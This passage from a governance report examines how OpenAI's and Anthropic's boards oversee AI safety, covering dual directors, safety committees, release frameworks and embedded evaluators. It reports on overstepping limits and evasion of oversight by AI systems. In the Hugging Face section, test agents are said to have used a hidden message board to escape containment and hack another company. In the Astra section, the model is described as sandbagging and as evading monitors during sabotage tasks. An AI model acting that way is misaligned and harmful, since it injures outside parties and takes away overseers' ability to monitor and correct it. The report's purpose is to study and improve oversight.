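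| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Foundation's board, September 2026 | Former OpenAI employee |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Chief executive | Common stockholders | Founder and stockholder |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Anthropic | President | Common stockholders | Founder and stockholder |
| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic | Investor at Spark Capital | Preferred stockholders | Spark invested in Anthropic |
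| Reed Hastings | Anthropic | Co-founded Netflix | Trust, 2025 | None prominent |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic | Former finance chief and White House official | Probably the trust, 2026 | None prominent |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic | Physician; runs the drug company Novartis | Trust, 2026 | None prominent |
| Vacant in October 2026 | Anthropic | | Trust's seat | |

### Business ties at OpenAI

The restructuring agreements require most of OpenAI Group PBC's directors to be independent, but the company's own board decides which relationships compromise independence. Not For Private Gain noted that Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company easily passes a test that considers only employment. It might fail a broader test, because a majority of the directors run companies that are significant customers or have other interests in the industry.

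A stock exchange's test would not necessarily be stricter. Under Nasdaq's rules, a customer's executive generally cannot count as an independent director of a company if the customer's payments exceed 5% of the company's annual revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. If a developer had annual revenue of $40 billion, a bank could pay it up to $2 billion a year and the bank's chief executive could still pass this test.

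This matters for Vélez and Vince, whose companies OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted their appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. They may also help the board assess risk. Vince was chief risk officer and treasurer at Goldman Sachs before joining BNY, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment. A customer can still be cautious, since a bank suffers if a model is unreliable or breaks into other companies' systems, and it can usually switch to another developer.

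Owning part of a supplier is a more serious conflict. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all had personal stakes in Cerebras. Altman also had a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company from which OpenAI was negotiating to buy power. His stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion in total.

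The review calls this a pattern of self-dealing, but it does not establish that OpenAI overpaid or that Altman and D'Angelo voted on these contracts. The stakes still matter for safety because they gain value when OpenAI buys more chips and electricity, even if the purchases do not increase its profits. Slowing the development of new models would probably reduce those purchases.

Five of the eight outside directors on OpenAI Group PBC's board lead other companies: Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. They need staff to follow events inside OpenAI, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive that September. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked about safety research staff, Taylor said that the public benefit corporation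 "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

Taylor was right that the Foundation does not need its own research laboratory, but overseeing safety still requires people who can investigate warnings. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but they did not understand what this meant until after the agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. A director working five hours a week would have been unlikely to notice what the engineers had missed. A small group of experts employed by the Foundation, with access to the company's incident records, would have had a better chance.

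### The directors who serve only the Foundation

Kolter and Christiano are the only members of the Foundation's board who owe no duty to OpenAI's other stockholders. They attend the company's board meetings as observers and cannot vote.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and evaluated advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. His earlier job ties him to the company, but it ended five years before his appointment, and few people without such experience could question OpenAI's researchers as effectively.

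The restructuring agreements gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to add a second director who did not also sit on the company's board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move after the attack on Hugging Face. That may be true, but a director appointed for appearances can still vote against management.

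How OpenAI met the requirement matters more than when it did so. OpenAI had said a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which would have removed someone from the company's board. Instead, the Foundation added a new director and kept all the directors who sat on both boards. It had appointed Vélez and Vince to both boards in July, so between July and September it gained more dual directors than nonprofit-only ones.

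As a result, the two directors who know the most about AI safety have no vote on the board that runs the company. They can influence it through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined. On matters outside the committee's authority, such as how much computing power to buy, they can only try to persuade the voting directors.

### Anthropic's directors

Two of Anthropic's six directors are executives of the company, and they are brother and sister. The other four, led by Hastings, do not work for the company. Most listed companies let only independent directors handle board nominations. KSL reported that Anthropic is using its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei, one of the two siblings, on its nominating committee. She therefore helps choose candidates who would evaluate her work and her brother's, though the Long-Term Benefit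 Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the directors.

The trust may be less free to choose that majority than it appears. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that the charter proposed for the listing added approval requirements for one of the trust's seats. If someone else can refuse the trust's candidate for that seat, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats.

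It has also been hard to tell which directors the trust chose. Loops inferred that Liddell was one of them, but Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei when it announced that the trust had chosen a majority. If he was right, an Anthropic executive held one of the seats meant to check management. Loops's inference fits the charter's division of seats better.

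Razavi has the clearest financial interest among the outside directors. She works at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's leaders. Earlier charters, according to loops, required either her approval or that of 61% of the directors for certain decisions listed in a secret agreement. Four votes on a board of seven are only 57%, so four trust-elected directors could not have made those decisions without her or one of the Amodeis. The charter in force by October 2026 no longer contained that rule, though loops suspected that other private agreements still gave her some special powers.

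Trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic, but this rule doesn't apply to the directors they elect. Those directors may also have ties through their own companies. If Novartis became a large customer, for example, Narasimhan would be in much the same position as Vélez and Vince.

The outside directors bring more experience of finance and regulated industries than of AI. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and helped take General Motors public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is relevant to safety because drug companies must decide how much testing is enough before a product reaches the public. But drug companies also need approval from a regulator, which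 provides an outside check on their directors' judgment.

None of the outside directors has made a career in AI safety. Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher, is probably the director best able to assess a dangerous-capability test, but he is also the chief executive whose plans the board is supposed to check. Kingston noted that Ben Bernanke, a trustee, had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. A trustee or director who isn't a specialist can take that danger seriously, but would still need independent advice on the tests.

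### Two duties in one vote

Suppose OpenAI Group PBC wants to list its shares and create a new class of stock that can vote for directors. It would need the Foundation's written consent, and nine people sit on both boards. As company directors, they have to balance stockholders' interests against the mission and the people the company affects, and they might reasonably support the plan because it would raise money. As Foundation directors, they have to consider whether the new stock would weaken the Foundation's control over the mission, and whether to demand something in return.

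A negotiator for the Foundation would want to know how much the company would concede, which the company's negotiator would want to hide. A dual director, who sits on both boards, knows both sides' positions and cannot use all that knowledge for one side without harming the other. Even if Kolter and Christiano both opposed the plan, the dual directors could outvote them nine to two.

Delaware's courts have dealt with this problem in ordinary companies. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the conglomerate Signal owned just over half of UOP and bought the rest for $21 a share. Two directors of both companies had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment, but they did not show it to UOP's other directors. The Delaware Supreme Court found the deal unfair to UOP's minority stockholders and held that a person on two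 boards owes each company full loyalty.

The conflict should be smaller on safety and security issues, where both boards must consider only the mission. It is more serious in decisions about funding, acquisitions and a stock market listing.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react, and people who also run the business would probably have anticipated this. But the same knowledge makes it harder for them to reject the business's plans. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

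### Remedies for divided loyalty

The simplest remedy is recusal, in which a director with a conflict takes no part in a decision. It works when few directors have the conflict. Altman and D'Angelo could both sit out a vote on Cerebras, and seven directors of OpenAI Group PBC would remain. Christiano, who is still a government adviser, is using recusal to deal with his two roles. As an adviser, he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models, so the government loses much of his expertise.

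Recusal does not work as well for a negotiation between the Foundation and the company, because all nine dual directors would have to withdraw. If all 11 directors attended and nine abstained, the other two votes would fall short of the usual requirement, a majority of the directors present. If only Kolter and Christiano attended, they would be too few for a valid meeting. The Foundation's board could solve this by giving the decision to a special committee of these two, which Christiano's appointment made possible.

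OpenAI Group PBC's whole board also serves the Foundation, so a judge would probably not regard any of its directors as disinterested in a deal between the two. To use a committee to get SB 21's protection from lawsuits over such a deal, the company would need to add directors who do not serve the Foundation. Separating the boards would protect Microsoft and the other stockholders as well as the Foundation.

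Separate lawyers would help the Foundation notice when its interests differ from the company's. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel. But lawyers follow their client's instructions, and most of the people instructing the Foundation's lawyers would also sit on the company's board. A lawyer chosen by Kolter and Christiano, and reporting only to them, would be a stronger safeguard.

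The restructuring agreements instead rely partly on annual training for dual directors. Training can tell them which duty applies, but it may not make their judgment less biased. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which participants acted as the two sides in a lawsuit over a traffic accident. They all read the same evidence, but the plaintiffs expected the judge to award much more than the defendants did. Telling participants about this bias did not reduce it. When participants in another experiment had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the share of negotiations that failed fell from 35% to 4%.

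Most participants were students and had much less at stake than an OpenAI director. Still, the results suggest a better use of the training time. Before each vote that affects both organisations, dual directors could write down the strongest reasons for the Foundation to refuse. Lawyers or the attorneys general could later check those notes, though directors might write them with that audience in mind.

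If nonprofit-only directors held a majority on the Foundation's board, they could outvote the dual directors, who also sit on the company's board. The Foundation could create that majority by appointing eight more nonprofit-only directors, which would expand the board to 19 members, or by keeping 11 members and asking four dual directors to leave the company's board. The second option requires fewer changes and would still leave five people on both boards to pass on knowledge of the business. OpenAI has not proposed either option.

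### Evidence from banks

Researchers cannot compare enough AI developers to learn which boards manage risk best. Banks are a useful substitute because they also take risks whose worst effects fall partly on outsiders, and because the financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested hundreds of them at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored each bank's risk management on measures such as whether its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee included an outside director with banking or finance experience, and how often the committee met. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. Over the whole period,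 a higher score was followed by smaller falls in the bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days.

Cautious banks may be more likely to hire powerful risk officers, so the scores may partly measure existing caution. The share price also reflects losses to stockholders, not to the public. Even so, the result supports giving an AI developer's head of safety high rank, good pay and regular access to directors. It also suggests that a knowledgeable committee needs to meet often and work with someone senior inside the company, which is a reason to worry about the Foundation's lack of oversight staff.

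In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis, measured from either their accounts or their share prices. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers found no evidence that powerful chief executives had filled their boards with compliant experts. They concluded that the experts had supported risks that looked good for stockholders at the time.

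The finding applies most directly to directors who are experts in finance and have a duty to stockholders. It is a reason not to assume that bankers will make OpenAI or Anthropic more cautious, even though Vince has managed risk for a living. It is much weaker evidence against appointing AI safety researchers, who specialise in finding dangers rather than profiting from risk. But an AI expert who wanted the company to beat its rivals could use the same knowledge to argue that a danger was manageable, so a board choosing an expert needs to consider the candidate's goals as well as their expertise.

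Independence did not clearly protect banks' investors either. In *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. One reason was that these firms raised more capital from investors, which made them safer for lenders but reduced the value of existing shares. The public might prefer that result even though stockholders would consider it poor performance. Similarly, an AI developer that delayed releasing a dangerous model could look bad in a study of share prices.

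### Evidence from companies that foundations own

OpenAI's structure is unusual in the United States, but foundations control many large companies in Denmark, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, compared such companies with other Danish firms and found that the foundation-owned ones borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Lower turnover may reflect patience, but it can also mean that nobody is pressing managers hard enough.

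Hansmann and Thomsen examined that possibility in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), a study of 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation's leadership was from the company's, including how much the two boards overlapped. Companies with greater separation performed better financially. Their explanation is that foundation directors who do not also run the company can judge its managers more objectively, much as an outside owner would.

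This is the closest evidence on OpenAI's dual directors, and it weakens the argument that a separate foundation board would damage the business. It does not directly show that separation would improve safety, because the researchers measured profits and many Danish foundations exist partly to keep a particular company alive. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, could require its company to give up profits or stop a project. A more independent Foundation board might insist on safety, or it might become a more demanding investor in the company that supplies nearly all of its wealth.

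## Board safety committees and the power to stop a release

The OpenAI Foundation supervises the company's safety work mainly through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a model's release. That power is useful only if the committee learns of a danger in time, and most of what it knows about OpenAI's models comes from the managers whose decisions it reviews.

### How a model reaches release at OpenAI

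OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. It covers capabilities that could help cause severe harm, such as designing biological weapons or hacking well-defended computer systems. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing ways of causing such harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

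Staff test the model and report its capabilities and planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the SAG's participation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The SSC can then demand more information, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different one.

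The SSC does not have to follow the thresholds. Suppose a model scores just below High for biology, but a tester suspects that it answered badly on purpose. The framework would allow OpenAI to release the model without the safeguards that a High rating requires, but the SSC could still insist on those safeguards or on another month of testing.

The framework dates from April 2025, before the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, yet it does not reflect the split between the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC or the SSC's right to demand safeguards. The framework also leaves the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which OpenAI was supposed to complete before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules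 after the Hugging Face breach*). About two weeks later, OpenAI released its first Critical model, still under the old version.

### The committee's members and powers

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Altman and three other directors led it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* also lists the chief scientist and the head of security as members. Altman was therefore helping to review safety decisions he was responsible for.

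The nonprofit's board gave the committee its present authority in September 2024. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter became chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. Paul Christiano joined two years later. If nobody else has joined or left, three of the five members also sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. Under the mission-only rule, these three must ignore stockholders' interests when they act for the committee, but they also help set the company's plans for revenue and computing power, which delaying a release would disrupt.

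The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee oversight of OpenAI's safety practices in developing and deploying models. It also requires OpenAI Group PBC to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. The state receives a copy of the contract, and the Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

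Neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's role is public. It is unclear whether the SSC can stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally. The memorandum lets the committee require "mitigation measures", which could be read to include a pause in training, but the only measure it names is halting a release. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warned that AI systems which automate AI research could soon cause a rapid acceleration in capabilities and an irreversible loss of control. A company could set off that process without releasing anything, so the power to halt releases might not be enough to prevent it.

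The chair's right to information also depends on what managers tell the company's directors. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information that board receives. The committee can request reports on its own initiative, but it first has to know that an issue exists.

Dedicated oversight staff would help, and the company cannot easily refuse to provide them, because under the memorandum the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about what support the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation's directors are therefore largely responsible for the lack of such staff.

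### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit. He said, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's sworn account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the committee approves whatever managers put in front of it. However, OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A formal delay could be a two-day wait for a missing report or a two-month wait for a better safeguard. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to publish these details.

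The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee's judgment, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept. Either way, it suggests that the SSC has not yet had to overrule a chief executive determined to release a model.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to escape their isolated environments and break into Hugging Face's systems. No release decision was pending, so the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release was of little use. The incident instead tested whether warnings from inside the company could reach the committee.

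OpenAI's staff had three main warnings. In May, a team noticed the agents' message board. On June 27, employees linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but did not stop them. On July 4, the server crashed. While rebuilding the server, OpenAI happened to erase the message board, which the agents had been using since May 12. The company resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

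OpenAI did not realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack, when Hugging Face had already announced the breach and gone to the police. Not For Private Gain quoted an OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and in March it had published an article about using it to monitor AI agents inside the company, but it had not run the software on these tests.

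Without hindsight, agents passing messages to each other could have looked like a curiosity in May, and a large AI laboratory probably sees many odd results. The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend. By then staff had linked the agents to suspicious activity and seen them crash a server, and a short pause to investigate would have done little harm compared with what followed.

No public evidence shows that any of these warnings reached the SSC before the attack. Either the committee received them and let the tests continue, or it was relying on a reporting system that missed the most serious safety problem in the company's recent history. The *Preparedness Framework* may have partly caused such a failure, because its reports cover what a model can do and how OpenAI plans to protect against it. A server crash during a test would not obviously have triggered one.

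### OpenAI's account and its critics

When OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on July 21, it announced that the SSC would oversee its investigation, according to Not For Private Gain. Three days later the company told Fortune (2026) that outside advisers were also involved and that it would publish a technical report. Overseeing the investigation was awkward for the SSC, because a full investigation would have to cover what the committee itself had known.

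OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a short independent investigation the same day. OpenAI promised tighter network controls, regular security tests and better monitoring of its research systems. It also concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack as unsafe, and later wrote that they would have prevented it.

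That claim may well be true, and it is relevant to whether customers were in danger. But it is based on tests run after the event. It also makes the decisions of June and July look worse, because OpenAI had effective safeguards and did not use them on an experiment that encouraged unreleased models to hack.

Several members of Congress were dissatisfied with OpenAI's explanation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September and called the company's failure to take stronger action "reckless". He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). TechSpot reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal sent separate questions about earlier containment failures and restrictions on the independent investigators. Representative Greg Casar told the company in a letter that its reply to his questions was insufficient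 because it had not released the logs he requested (Office of Rep. Casar).

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧*, noted on September 10 that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about his position.

### The release of Astra

The breach came while OpenAI was preparing a much more capable model, Astra, which was not involved. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its testing and slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready.

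The new precautions included extra monitoring, whose computing overhead Constantin put at about 20%. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating but judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model to customers on September 3, about six weeks after disclosing the breach.

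OpenAI had good evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave each model very hard hacking tasks and left surrounding security systems exposed as bait. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relied on its other filters to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse.

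OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had instructed the model to do these things, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

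Directors would have had to decide how far to trust the good results if the model had also become harder to monitor. A model may leave the bait alone because it suspects a test. The monitoring that OpenAI had just expanded at great cost depends partly on reading Astra's reasoning, which the model can now control better.

Neither of OpenAI's two September documents mentions the SSC. According to 凤凰网, the committee had the final say on Astra's release, so it presumably approved the model or chose not to stop it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for the pause in training, imposed conditions or accepted management's judgment. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards for Critical models when it needed them, instead of following standards written in advance. The lack of an agreed standard for a Critical model also made the committee's job harder, because its members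 had to decide what counted as enough protection while they were assessing Astra's.

Christiano joined the SSC six days after the release. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He did not intend his appointment as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and urged people to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

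By that standard, OpenAI's strongest decision came later in September, when it dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quotation in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credited OpenAI but argued that a private company should not make such decisions alone.

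The public does not know what part, if any, the SSC played in that decision. If managers cancel a dangerous model themselves, the committee has nothing to veto, so few vetoes do not prove that a committee is weak. The SSC matters most when test results are ambiguous and the company badly wants to release the model, and the public knows least about those cases.

### Anthropic's board and its safety policy

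Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but it is much less clear than at OpenAI that directors have a specific power to halt a release. Under the company's published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, executives have been responsible for deciding and directors for staying informed.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force from May 2025, staff prepared reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decided whether to release the model and shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees were to receive the report on safeguards, along with any internal and external feedback, before the release. Neither the trustees nor the directors had to approve the decision.

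The board could still overrule the chief executive, but the directors would have to call a meeting and win a majority, probably against his vote. The SSC already has written authority to stop a release and does not need the agreement of OpenAI Group PBC's board. Having a specific power also makes intervention seem more normal, whereas a board that has never stopped a release may see doing so as a hostile act against its management.

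Anthropic's policy gave directors another source of information. Employees could anonymously report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to bring complaints about that officer to board members. It also promised to protect people who made reports, and not to use contracts that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not promise protection from retaliation.

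In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped its earlier commitments to pause even if competitors carried on. The company had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The old policy required the board to approve changes and the company to consult the LTBT, so the directors presumably agreed to this one. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority of the board until April, so the trust had not chosen most of the directors who considered the change.

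Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues cited this as more transparent than some competitors' unexplained changes. The change itself can also be defended, because a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, and a promise it would abandon under pressure doesn't protect anyone.

But a cautious director could have used the old commitment to argue that the company had already promised to stop and needed a good reason to break its word. Now she has to persuade colleagues to accept what the company would lose by pausing while rivals keep going. Stelling and colleagues warned of a related problem across the industry, where several developers judge their own risks relative to those of competitors. If each company relaxes its standards because another has done so, all can end up with weaker standards than any would have chosen alone.

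### How the published policies compare

For SaferAI, a research organisation, Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of 12 developers. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

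Anthropic had the highest overall score, at only 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. On governance alone, Google DeepMind scored 12%, Meta 15% and xAI 16%, all below the median of 20%.

| Commitment in the published framework | OpenAI | Anthropic | Best score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 90% (Naver) |
| An oversight body besides the board | 0% | 75% | 10% (Google DeepMind) |
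| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 25% (Microsoft, G42 and Cohere) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Outside audit or review | 50% | 75% | 90% (G42) |
| All governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 38% (G42) |

OpenAI scored 90% for board committees because its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and the board can reverse management's decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90% because it leaves the final decision to its board or a risk management committee, which on paper goes further than OpenAI's arrangement. Anthropic scored 25% because its directors approved the policy and saw the reports, but it had no designated risk committee. It did better on the next criterion because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nine of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for board committees.

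These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues note that companies may do more or less than they promise. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation it had committed to publish. A framework could also score well by promising a process that works badly in practice. OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight months before its staff let the hacking tests resume, apparently without anyone asking the board. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which is a reason for some caution about G42's high marks.

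The scores for Anthropic predate the third version of its policy, but the scores still help show what each company lacks. OpenAI's committee is strong on paper, but the company's framework includes no internal audit through which the committee could learn whether staff are following the rules.

### What the law adds to a board's information

Directors can learn some things about safety because the law requires developers to write them down. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety framework that covers the internal use of models as well as releases. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was unclear what would count as a violation.

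SB 53's reporting rules are probably more useful to a board than its fines. Large developers must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. An engineer worried about the agents' message board in May could have used the anonymous channel to warn the directors. But a quarterly summary would have been too slow for the decisions of early July, when the tests restarted only ten days after the advice to continue.

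The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its narrower Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain found that it omits several commitments in the *Preparedness Framework*, including the SAG's role in judging whether safeguards are sufficient and the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. The narrower framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests. A director who asked whether the company was complying with its legal framework could therefore be told truthfully that it was, even if staff were ignoring the stricter *Preparedness Framework*.

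Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code also asks them to make someone, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing severe risks, and to arrange for that body to receive independent assurance that the company's safety measures work. This is close to what Stelling and colleagues found missing from most frameworks. The code makes it harder for directors to justify a lack of oversight, though it does not tell a committee when to stop a model.

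### Assessors inside the company

Outside experts used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that nobody can check these by testing the model alone.

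METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which confidential details it could include. A private report like this could be very valuable to a board if managers pass it on.

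After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman made a similar promise on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including during training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

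NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the arrangement as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the pledge but considered the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. The assessors publish their own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers notice if OpenAI has kept evaluators away from something important.

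Better information will achieve little if it reaches only the managers who want to release the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. OpenAI could address this by letting the evaluators report directly to its board's Safety and Security Committee. Financial auditing offers a precedent. Since 2002, US law has required the outside auditors of a listed company to report to a committee of independent directors, because managers have an interest in what the auditors find.

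## Who can hold a board to its duties

If a safety committee ignores the information it receives, someone outside the board has to act against the directors. At OpenAI, attorneys general have the broadest powers, because a charity controls the company. No charity controls Anthropic, so its directors answer mainly to the trust, the stockholders and the laws that govern any business.

### Attorneys general

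The people a charity exists to help usually cannot sue its directors, so the attorney general acts for them. An attorney general can demand documents and ask a court to block a transaction, recover money or remove directors. The state still has to overcome the business judgment rule and prove a breach of duty. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* quotes a spokesman for Delaware's attorney general as saying that official involvement in a charity's corporate structure "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals.

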